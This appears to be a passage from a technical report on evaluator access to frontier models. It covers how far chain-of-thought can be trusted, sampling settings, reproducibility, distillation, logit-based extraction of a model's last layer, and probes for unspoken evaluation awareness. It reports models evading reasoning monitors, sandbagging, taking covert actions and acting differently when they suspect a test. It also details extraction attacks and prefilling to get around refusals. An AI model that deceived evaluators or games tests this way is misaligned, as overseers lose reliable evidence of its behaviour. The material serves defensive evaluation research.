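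OpenAI stresses that the findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has found no sign that Astra can hide useful reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. A monitor that reads the reasoning still does substantially better than one that sees only actions. Some of the decline may be particular to Astra, and OpenAI is studying whether it can be reversed. The cause is unclear, but OpenAI is quite confident that Astra's architecture does not explain its greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts still fear that the design, which uses looped transformers, will encourage other companies to go further and build models whose reasoning people cannot read.

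The institute should still ask for the raw chain of thought, because a written admission of sandbagging is strong evidence that the model sandbagged. Finding no admission gives only weak support to an upper-bound claim, and that support is getting weaker.

A setting that turns the reasoning off would help the institute judge how much the missing text matters. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models, and AISI's tests suggested that the length of such tasks may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to offer the setting to customers, so an evaluator would have to negotiate for it.

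### Settings that change the answer

Temperature determines how often the model's less likely answers appear. At a temperature of zero, the serving code always takes the most likely token. The toy model from earlier gave token A a probability of 0.64 and B a probability of 0.24. If the only working solution to a programming task began with B, the model would fail every time at temperature zero. At a temperature of one, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of ten attempts began with B. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied but also introduces more mistakes, so an evaluator looking for the model's best performance should try several temperatures.

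Top-p is a setting that discards unlikely tokens. The serving code adds up token probabilities, starting with the most likely token, until they reach a chosen total, p, then draws only from the tokens it has counted. In the toy model, the probabilities of A and B add up to 0.88, so with p set to 0.9 the code also includes C and discards D.

Suppose D is the start of a harmful answer. The model gives it a probability of 0.03, so 100 ordinary draws would show it at least once over 95% of the time. With top-p at 0.9, even a million draws would not show it. If the company tested with this setting and later sold the model without it, customers would see behaviour that the evaluation could not have found. An evaluator who reports that a behaviour never occurred therefore needs to know the value of top-p, and preferably to set it to one, which keeps every token.

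A stop rule sets when the serving code ends an answer, for example after 2,000 tokens or at the first blank line. If the token limit is too low, it cuts off a long solution before it is complete, and the harness marks it as a failure. The harness should record which answers reached the limit so the evaluator can separate them from genuine mistakes.

Some interfaces let the user write the beginning of the model's answer. Models often refuse in their first few words, so if the harness begins the answer with "The vulnerable line is", the model may complete the sentence instead of refusing. This can remove some of the same false negatives as a helpful-only variant does. It also makes the format of the answers more predictable, which reduces grading errors. If the supplied words contain a hint, the score will partly measure the evaluator's own knowledge.

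### Editing the model's reasoning

An interface can also let the harness edit the chain of thought before the model continues from it. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this to find out whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested.

Researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. Removing reasoning about being evaluated from the model's chain of thought raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

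The experiment isolates the effect of the written suspicion by changing the reasoning and holding the task constant. Reading the transcripts alone could not have done this, because the situations in which o3 mentioned a test may also have given it less incentive to act covertly, and a comparison would have mixed the two effects.

The result seems to conflict with what Knecht and colleagues found, which is that reasoning models that mention a test behave much as they otherwise would. Different models and tasks could explain the disagreement. The o3 experiment also covers only one model, which is now old, and inserted text may affect a model differently from a suspicion the model reached by itself. The starting rates of 13.2% and 24.5% suggest that the two halves of the experiment used different sets of runs, so the sizes of their effects are hard to compare. Still, an 11-point increase is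 too large to ignore when the evaluator wants to know how a model will behave after release.

Apollo Research notes that standard black-box access does not permit this kind of experiment. An enclave interface could permit it mainly by accepting more kinds of requests, without returning any numbers from inside the model. The harness would need to receive the raw chain of thought and send back an edited copy, and the serving code would need to treat that copy as the model's own earlier text.

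The method requires reasoning to edit and can't be used on an empty chain of thought, so Astra's shorter reasoning could also make such experiments less useful.

### Why the same seed can give different text

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in sampling. Even with the same prompt, settings and seed, a model often gives different answers because of the way computers round numbers.

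Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101, so the order of the additions changes the result. AI processors keep more digits, but they also perform billions of additions, in an order that depends on the size of the job.

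A server normally processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The size and shape of the batch depend on who else is using the server, so the additions for the same prompt can happen in a different order each time. This usually changes the logits only slightly, but the change can matter when two tokens are almost tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which one logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step of an answer. This put a different token first, and the rest of the text diverged.

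Rounding can also change the result of random sampling. In the toy model, the serving code might draw a random number between zero and one and choose A if the number is below A's probability. If the seed produces 0.6439 and rounding moves A's probability from 0.64391 to 0.64389, the choice changes from A to B.

These differences are common. With ordinary batching, Qi and colleagues got the same text in only 52.59% of comparisons when the other requests in the batch changed. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of hosted models run with settings that should have made every run identical. On some tasks, the gap between the best and worst outcomes available from repeated runs still reached 70%.

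Running the institute's test alone in an enclave removes other customers' requests, but the results may still vary. Qi and colleagues found that one of the standard software components for NVIDIA's H100, the processor in both enclave trials, gave varying results even with a single request at a time. The variation stopped when they disabled that component.

Since 2025, researchers have developed several ways to make the output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rewrote the basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34.35% in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, as reported in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and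 Reproducible RL Training* (2025). It also tied the random numbers to a seed for each request, which made sampling at temperatures above zero repeatable too.

The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. Zhao and colleagues found that fixed-order operations reduced throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second, by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could slow a whole batch by 56%. Its remedy is to generate text the fast way, check it with a repeatable method and redo any part that differs.

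Other systems keep the fast operations and fix the shape of the batch instead. CoRun processes each prompt separately, then fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model writes its answers. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with fixed-order operations. BlockLock fixes the shape used for one protected request and lets the other requests vary. Qi and colleagues say this adds only 0.5% to 0.8% to the time taken by ordinary batching in PyTorch, a common AI software library.

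Modes described as "deterministic" do not guarantee identical results in every case. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program. Most configurations gave identical logits every time with a small Llama model, but all four configurations produced mismatches in every kind of test with a small version of Google's Gemma 3. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons, and they proved that its scheduling and storage of earlier results do not change the logits. The proof assumes that the compiler is correct, and Vosti is slower than SGLang's repeatable mode.

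CoRun is guaranteed to produce the same text only on the same hardware and software, with the model split across the same number of processors. To repeat a test a year later, an institute would need the company to keep the whole system unchanged, including the software versions. The published check of CoRun's repeatability is also small, with 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer.

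The institute can probably tolerate the loss of speed. The slowed server in the LLM-42 test produced about 415 tokens per second, and at that rate the institute's 100,000 tokens would take about four minutes. A frontier model would take longer, but even a few hours would be short compared with the legal negotiations.

Evaluators don't need identical text to get a reliable score, because the standard error already allows for random variation between answers. Identical text matters more when they change one thing and attribute the difference to that change, as in the experiment on o3. It would also let an outsider replay part of a test to check that the company ran it honestly.

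### What text gives away

A company can copy some of a model's abilities from text alone by training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its model Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Just Security reports that three leading American developers disclosed such campaigns that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

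The table compares the size of the campaigns Anthropic describes with the size of some evaluations. A run can contain many exchanges, so the last two rows understate the amount of text.

| Activity | Volume |
|---|---|
| MiniMax's campaign | More than 13 million exchanges |
| Moonshot AI's campaign | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| DeepSeek's campaign | More than 150,000 exchanges |
| The institute's 500 questions, asked once | 500 exchanges |
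| The same questions, asked 100 times each | 50,000 exchanges |
| Apollo Research's data-labelling test of Astra | 30,000 runs |
| AISI's security test of Astra, for each version of the instructions | About 500 runs |

A single pass through the institute's 500 questions would yield 500 exchanges, a poor basis for training a rival model. The three campaigns together involved about 32,000 times as many. At 100 attempts per question, the institute would collect 50,000 exchanges, a third as many as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. These would still be much less useful to a competitor because they would cover only 500 questions, while the campaigns' prompts were deliberately varied and covered programming, tool use and reasoning.

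The figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Its post does not show how much the campaigns improved the rival models, so an evaluator cannot use it to work out how many exchanges would be harmless.

Even short replies can be useful for training another model, so limiting their length would not remove the risk. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could guide another model's training.

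On its public service, Anthropic looks for distillation in traffic patterns, such as thousands of similar prompts from linked accounts. It could not do this inside an enclave that hides the evaluator's prompts, but it could cap the number of requests and tokens, which the model compartment can enforce without reading the text. Limiting what leaves through the release channel provides stronger protection, since no one can train a model on answers that never leave the enclave.

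The raw chain of thought is more valuable to a competitor than the final answers because it shows the steps as well as the result. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Hiding the chain of thought therefore prevents only some copying. The evaluation harness could read the raw text inside the enclave and release only a count, such as the number of answers in which the model mentioned being tested.

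Sampled text can also reveal the company's decoding settings, such as its default temperature. Charnock and colleagues list these settings among the non-public information a company might share with evaluators. Suppose the harness asks the toy model the same question many times. At a temperature of one, 64% of the answers are A and 24% are B. At the company's hidden default, 86% are A and 12% are B.

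Dividing the logits by the temperature also divides the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by the same number. That logarithm is ln(64/24), or about 1, at temperature 1 and ln(86/12), or about 2, under the default, so the default temperature must be about 0.5. A hidden top-p setting would show up as a token that appears regularly at temperature 1 but never under the default.

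Revealing the sampling settings is probably a minor loss for the company, and an evaluator needs to know them anyway to judge whether the results apply to the finished product. The company could disclose them to the institute under a confidentiality agreement. It should be more careful about letting the harness add a chosen amount to a token's logit, because with enough queries the harness can recover the logits from how the answers change.

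## Log-probabilities and logits

Log-probabilities show an evaluator how likely the model was to write its answer or a different one, while text alone shows only the answer it wrote. The drawback is that they can also reveal the size and contents of the model's last layer. How much they reveal depends on how many the harness can collect and whether it can choose which ones.

### Scoring a fixed answer

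Suppose each of the institute's 500 questions has four possible answers. The harness sends a question and asks for the log-probability of the correct letter. The toy model from earlier returns −0.44, which is a probability of 0.64. The average of these probabilities over all 500 questions is the average score the model would get if the institute ran the test many times.

Scoring with the model's probabilities removes the error that comes from randomly sampling answers. Suppose the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half, so its expected score is 60%. If the harness samples one answer per question, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. If it uses the probabilities, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, as if the institute had written 2.7 times as many questions. The remaining error comes from the choice of questions,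 and giving evaluators more access through the interface cannot reduce it.

Probabilities can also show progress that doesn't appear in the text output. If a new version of the model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 20% but still gives a wrong answer a higher probability, both versions score zero at temperature zero.

Scoring a longer answer takes no extra requests. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the string has a probability of 0.0001 and a log-probability of −9.21. The model can compute all three token probabilities in a single pass because it already has the string and does not have to generate it.

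The evaluator needs to know which settings the log-probabilities assume. A's log-probability is −0.44 at a temperature of 1 but would be −0.15 at 0.5. A harness that receives only A's log-probability cannot convert it from one temperature to another, because the conversion depends on the other tokens, so the serving code should do this. A sandbagging model can give the right answer a low probability, just as it can write a wrong answer.

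### An output that appears once in 10,000 tries

Suppose the three-token string above is a password that the model must keep secret. The chance that it never appears in n samples is 0.9999 to the power of n, which falls to 5% only when n reaches about 30,000. Even then, the institute could not estimate the rate well from a single appearance. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about a million samples, whereas one scoring call gives the rate directly.

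The advantage grows as the output becomes rarer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that an estimate from *n* samples is almost always zero when the true probability is far below 1/*n*. Such an estimate cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, whereas a scoring call would return log-probabilities of about −23 and −46.

Small probabilities matter when a model has many users. An output with a probability of one in a million would appear about 1,000 times in a billion requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When the researchers took only the most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least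 one harmful reply to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%.

### From one string to a kind of behaviour

The password is an easy case because only one string counts. Most harmful behaviours can take many forms, so scoring one form gives only a lower bound on the total probability of the behaviour.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, met this problem when they studied how often Claude models would give instructions for making dangerous substances. For each substance, they scored one fixed sentence that contained such an instruction. This took little compute, but it missed sentences that gave the same instruction in a different order. They also sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword, which came closer to measuring the behaviour but took much more compute.

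Their aim was to use a small test to predict the worst result among a much larger number of requests. They wrote many versions of each request and measured the probability, p, that each would produce the harmful output. They then converted each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Statistical theory suggests that the highest such scores often rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

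Suppose the highest probability among 1,000 requests is 0.001, which gives a score of −1.93. If the line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in requests, the predicted score for 100,000 requests is −0.93. That corresponds to a probability of about 8%, which would be a serious risk in use even though it looked negligible in the test.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of request as the evaluator did, so it could fail badly against an attacker who learns from each refusal.

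Angell and colleagues use a different method, called importance sampling, to measure a whole class of outputs. They make an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers often, and sample from that version. They then correct for the fact that the ordinary model would have written those answers less often. With k sampled answers, the estimate is

(1/k) × the sum, over all harmful answers, of (probability under the ordinary model ÷ probability under the unsafe version)

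Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the ordinary model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The ordinary model's estimated probability of writing a harmful answer is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In tests on open models, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

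The researchers made their unsafe versions by steering, which requires more access than log-probabilities, but they mention prompting as an alternative. The harness could sample answers under a system prompt that encourages harm, then score each answer with and without that prompt. This would need only text and scoring calls, but the estimate could be misleading if the prompt produced different kinds of harmful answers from those the ordinary model tends to write.

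An accurate estimate for one request may also be a poor predictor for a similar request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from less than one in a million to 19%. An evaluator who wants to claim an upper bound therefore has to test many wordings, however precisely the interface measures each one.

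Models that reason before answering are even harder to score. The probability of an answer depends on every chain of thought that could lead to it, and each chain is extremely unlikely. A 1,000-token chain with a typical token probability of 0.6 has a total probability of about 10⁻²²². The harness can score the answer straight after the question, but that measures how likely the answer is without reasoning. It can also sample many chains and score the answer after each one, but this adds little if the reasoning has already settled the answer, because each probability will be close to zero or one. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to reasoning models, but they tested only models that answer directly, in a single reply.

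### Checking for memorised questions

If the institute once tested an older model through an ordinary API, the company may have trained its new model on the test questions. The institute can use scoring calls to check for this in two ways.

The institute could have prepared for this by putting a random string of 32 hexadecimal digits in the file with its questions. A model that wasn't trained on the file can do no better than chance on the digits, so the log-probability of the string should be about −89. If it is −10, the string was almost certainly in the training data. But a company that wanted to hide its use of the questions could have deleted the string before training.

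The order of the questions can also help show whether a model has seen the file. The harness can score the file in its original order and in 99 random orders. If the institute arranged the questions arbitrarily and the model has never seen the file, the original order has a 1% chance of scoring highest. Passing this check does not prove that the questions are new to the model, because it may have learned them separately or in different wording.

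### Why logits reveal the model's width

The illustrative model computes its 100,000 logits by multiplying the matrix W by a final hidden state of only 8,192 numbers. An attacker who collects enough logits can work out the length of that hidden state, called the hidden width, h.

Take the toy model, which has a hidden width of two, and add a fifth token, E. Three prompts produce the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The attacker sees neither these nor the rows of W, only the logits in the last three columns:

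| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (0.5, −1) | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| E | (−1, −1) | −3 | −4 | −2 |

Each logit for prompt 3 is twice the logit for prompt 1 minus the logit for prompt 2. The attacker can work this out from tokens A and B alone, by solving 2a + b = 3 and a + 3b = −1 to get a = 2 and b = −1. The attacker can then use the same multipliers to predict the logits for C, D and E.

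This works for any further prompt, because every hidden state with two numbers is a combination of the first two hidden states. The rank of the table is the number of columns an attacker needs to predict the rest. Here it is two, the same as the hidden width. For a model with a hidden width of 8,192, the attacker would normally need 8,192 columns.

Log-probabilities reveal almost as much as logits. For each prompt, they differ from the logits by a single constant, the log of the softmax denominator. Subtracting one token's log-probability from all the others cancels that constant.

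### Recovering the last layer

Computers round their numbers, so no column of real logits is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, a calculation that splits a table into independent patterns and measures the strength of each. The first h patterns are strong and the rest contain only rounding error, so the width is the number of patterns before the strength drops sharply. In tests on six open models, the estimate was within one of the true width for five. The exception was the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

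The table also contains a copy of W multiplied by an unknown matrix, which is two-by-two in the toy example. There, the logits for the first two prompts give A the row (2, 1), B the row (1, 3) and D the row (−1, 2). The attacker cannot undo the multiplication from the logits, because a model with these rows and suitably altered hidden states would give the same logits for every prompt. The multiplication preserves linear relationships between rows, so D's row equals B's row minus A's in both the true matrix and the copy.

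Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on OpenAI's models with the company's permission:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

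OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers did not copy the matrices of the last three models, and they agreed not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models.

The attack did not recover the rest of any model. W would hold about 819 million of the illustrative model's 70 billion weights, or 1.2%. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because those layers do more than multiply by a matrix. They also know of no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The width is more informative because it gives a rival a clue to the size of the whole model.

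### Rebuilding the logits from partial replies

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a chosen amount, called a logit bias, to the logits of particular tokens. Users could combine these two features to rebuild the full list of logits.

Suppose the original four-token toy model returns only its top two log-probabilities, normally −0.44 for A and −1.44 for B, so D stays hidden. The attacker adds 10 to D's logit, which makes D the most likely token. The model now returns −0.001 for D and −7.001 for A, so D's biased logit is 7 above A's. Subtracting the added 10 shows that D's true logit is 3 below A's.

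With five log-probabilities per reply, the attacker can use one token for comparison and learn four new values. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) calculate in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that collecting a full list this way takes 25,000 requests for a vocabulary of 100,000. Once the attacker has enough full lists to cover all h dimensions, each new list needs only about h entries, and the attacker can calculate the rest as in the toy example.

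A limit on the number of requests may not stop this. Carlini and colleagues used the logit bias to make a model repeat one token many times, so a single request returned a new set of log-probabilities at every repetition. A company that wants to limit the leak should therefore count the log-probabilities it returns as well as the requests.

Removing log-probabilities is not enough either if the logit bias remains. At a temperature of zero, the toy model always writes A. The attacker can adjust the bias on B until the answer changes, which happens when the bias reaches the gap between the logits of A and B, in this case one. By adjusting the biases on many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues needed only about 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when each reply included five log-probabilities.

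### The same leak as an audit tool

Finlayson and colleagues discovered the leak at about the same time as Carlini's team. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo and found the drop in strength between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because errors in the data can only make the width look larger and designers often choose powers of two. From that width, they inferred that the model probably used about seven billion weights for each token. The estimate of the weights is much less certain than the estimate of the width, because it depends on the model having ordinary proportions.

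They regard the leak as a feature that companies might want to keep, because it lets customers check which model they are using. A model's possible logits form a flat space inside the much larger space of all logits, like a sheet of paper in a room. Changing the hidden system prompt moves the logits within the sheet, while retraining the whole model moves the sheet itself. Customers could detect either change without seeing any weights.

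An attacker who has copied the sheet can invent new logits that lie on it, so a match with the sheet is weak proof of where an output came from. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that is harder to fake. Most models scale the final activations to a fixed length just before the last layer, which places them on the surface of a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse that is different for each model. In tests with four open models, outputs fit the ellipse of the model that produced them better than any other model's, by several orders of magnitude. The method could also tell the finished Olmo 2 from a version saved just before the end of training.

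Copying the ellipse takes far more data than copying W. For a model with a width of 8,192, an attacker would need about 34 million lists of log-probabilities, which would cost more than $16 million at a comparable service's September 2025 prices. The researchers estimated that fitting an ellipse to the data would take thousands of years with their method, but they have not proved that no faster method exists. If the company gave the ellipse to a trusted party, that party could use it to check which model had produced a list of probabilities. This is one possible way to detect model substitution.

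The wide replies that make audits more useful can also expose prompts, including the evaluator's. Finlayson and colleagues note that other researchers have trained models to reconstruct a prompt from the log-probabilities that follow it. Full lists of log-probabilities could therefore reveal the company's hidden system prompt to the harness, and the institute's questions to anyone who received the lists as evidence that the test had taken place.

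### Learning to imitate a model from its probabilities

Probabilities are also better for distillation than text. A sampled answer from the toy model only trains a copy to write "A", while the full list trains it to match the toy model's probabilities for all four letters. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes such copying cheaper, but argue that companies already faced this threat.

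More recent work suggests that logits have a simple structure across whole passages. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built large tables of logits with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. In a wide range of open models, a table of much lower rank closely approximated the original. The small width of the last layer does not explain this, because it limits only the logits for a single position.

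Golowich and colleagues used this pattern to write the row for a target prompt as a weighted combination of rows for unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. They then sent the model only the unrelated prompts and combined its logits to produce a coherent answer to the target prompt. For OLMo-1b, a small open model, the result was closer to the model's real behaviour than partly trained versions of it were. A company that watches for suspicious prompts might miss this kind of copying.

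The theory also gives a reason to treat logits differently from text. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines a model's logit rank as the highest rank of any such table. Golowich and colleagues prove that an attacker who can query logits can efficiently learn a model with low logit rank. Under a standard assumption about which problems are hard, some of these models cannot be learned efficiently from text samples alone. Real language models fit the definition only approximately, so the proof does not show that anyone could copy a frontier model this way. But it makes providing many logits look riskier than the attacks on the last layer alone would suggest.

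### How providers responded

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it reported, which blocked the cheapest attacks. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave any access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. An outside evaluator may therefore have to negotiate for log-probabilities that any paying customer could once get.

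Carlini and colleagues also suggest that the company disguise the width by adding extra dimensions to the last layer and filling them with weak random noise, so that an attacker counts too many. They made the 768-wide version of GPT-2 look 1,024 wide this way. Adding enough noise to the logits themselves would stop the attack altogether, but it could also make them less useful to an evaluator.

It is difficult for a public service to limit how many logits a user can collect for any one prompt, because the provider has to track every user's requests and an attacker can spread them over many accounts. Both problems are much smaller in an enclave, where the model compartment serves only one harness. The limit should be a round number chosen without reference to the width h, since a limit calculated from h would reveal it.

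### Comparing the designs

The table shows how much an attacker would have to collect through each of four possible interfaces to find a hidden width of 8,192. The attacker needs slightly more than 8,192 prompts and the values of slightly more than 8,192 tokens for each prompt, or about 67 million numbers in total.

| Interface | What the harness receives | What an attacker needs to find the width |
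|---|---|---|
| Full logits | A number for every token in the vocabulary | About 8,200 generated tokens |
| Top five log-probabilities, with logit bias | Five numbers per generated token, four of them new | About 17 million generated tokens |
| Top five log-probabilities, without logit bias | Five numbers per generated token, which the harness cannot choose | No method known to Finlayson and colleagues in 2024 |
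| Scoring only | One number for each string the harness supplies | About 67 million calls |

Full logits are very difficult to protect with a budget. The institute's 500 answers contain 100,000 tokens, so an honest evaluation would collect 12 times as many lists of logits as an attacker needs. The release channel could still keep the copied matrix inside the enclave, because its 819 million weights take up about 13 billion bits. But the width fits in 14 bits, so the company has to protect it at the query interface.

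Returning the top five log-probabilities without allowing a logit bias is much safer, and it shows the evaluator which other tokens were likely. It is of little use for rare outputs, which seldom reach the top five. The protection holds only if the harness cannot choose the returned tokens some other way. A prompt that tells the model to pick from a list of unusual words might bring some of them into the top five, and Carlini and colleagues warn that free control over other sampling settings could also leak logits.

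Rounding log-probabilities is weak protection by itself. Rounding to two decimal places may hide the weakest of the 8,192 patterns, but an attacker can often recover them by collecting outputs for more prompts, because rounding errors tend to average out. An attacker who can set a logit bias can also raise a token's logit in tiny steps until the rounded value changes, which reveals the digits that rounding removed.

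A scoring-only call meets most of the institute's needs. Scoring four answers to each of 500 questions takes 2,000 calls. If the institute also scores ten wordings of each question and checks a few thousand rare strings, it will still use fewer than 30,000. A budget of 100,000 calls would leave plenty of room for errors and reruns. An attacker who used the whole budget to fill a square table of prompts and tokens could cover about 316 of each, which would reveal the model's width only if that width were below 316.

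The call budget has to be explicit because the server's limited speed will not protect the model on its own. A server that handled 1,000 scoring calls a second could answer 67 million in about 19 hours. Copying the whole matrix would take about 819 million calls, or nine and a half days at that rate.

The company can also limit how many different continuations the harness may score after the same text. With a limit of 100, each prompt would give the attacker 100 numbers about a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, so adding more prompts would not reveal the width. The model compartment would have to apply the limit to the prompt and the supplied string together, or the harness could get around it by moving words from one to the other. An attacker might also try many prompts that differ only by a space or a comma, hoping that their hidden states are nearly identical, so the company should keep the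 overall budget as well.

These limits guard against recovery of the last layer. Their protection against the kind of imitation Golowich and colleagues describe is less certain, because an approximate copy may need fewer numbers than an exact one. The largest tables in that study compared up to 10,000 prompts with 10,000 continuations, far more than a budget of 100,000 calls allows, but smaller tables showed the same pattern. A scoring call covers only the answers the institute thinks to ask about, so the harness still needs to sample text.

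## Activations and steering

A scoring call shows how likely a model is to give a particular answer, but not whether the model recognised the question as a test or could have given a better answer. The model's activations may contain this information even when its text does not. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover such risks.

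### How probes and steering work

A linear probe turns an activation into a single number. Suppose each of a model's activations is a list of three numbers, and the institute wants a probe for evaluation awareness. It writes pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, except that one prompt in each pair says the situation is a test. It runs them through the model and averages the activations at one layer, which gives (2, 1, 3) for the prompts that mention a test and (1, 2, 1) for the others. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (1, −1, 2).

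To score a new activation, the probe multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the results, a calculation called a dot product. For the activation (1.5, 1, 2.5), the score is

1.5 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 2.5 × 2 = 5.5

The two averages score 7 and 1, so a natural threshold is halfway between them, at 4. The new activation scores above 4, so the probe flags it as a sign of evaluation awareness.

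Steering can use the same direction. Subtracting half of it from (1.5, 1, 2.5) gives (1, 1.5, 1.5), which scores only 2.5. The later layers then take this altered vector as input.

A high probe score shows that an activation resembles those from the test prompts, perhaps only because the prompts all contain the word "exam". If steering along the direction changes the model's behaviour more than steering along unrelated directions does, the direction probably has some influence on that behaviour.

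The company can offer probes either by sending whole activations to the harness, which can then apply any probe, or by running the probe in the model compartment and returning only the score. For the illustrative model, the second option returns one number instead of 8,192, but the evaluator can't search the activations for something unexpected.

### Suspicions that the model does not write down

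Anthropic reads activations with a pair of language models called a natural language autoencoder. The verbaliser takes a single activation and describes it in English, and the reconstructor tries to recreate the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

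For its Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used the verbaliser to look for evaluation awareness in automated audits, which are simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. It first removed scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring. The verbaliser then described the activation just before each of the model's replies, and a grader looked for signs that the model suspected a test.

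The grader found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in the remaining 7.6%. Apollo Research reports unspoken awareness, which the text doesn't mention, in 6.5% of turns and spoken awareness in 0.8%. The other 0.3% or so probably showed both. Because a conversation has many turns, the share of conversations with some unspoken awareness was higher, at about 29%.

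In one of these conversations, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium. In its written reasoning, it discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser's output described a safety evaluation.

Anthropic also checked 465 transcripts of its own staff using the model for programming. The verbaliser flagged unspoken awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%), so it does not flag awareness indiscriminately. But ordinary programming has lower stakes than conversations about uranium, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real high-stakes conversations. A simple probe made from pairs of prompts was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Without an independent record of what the model believed, we can't determine which was right.

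Anthropic's later *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports higher rates in an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while programming, it showed signs of being aware of the test 16% of the time, although it never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations on Claude's public service.

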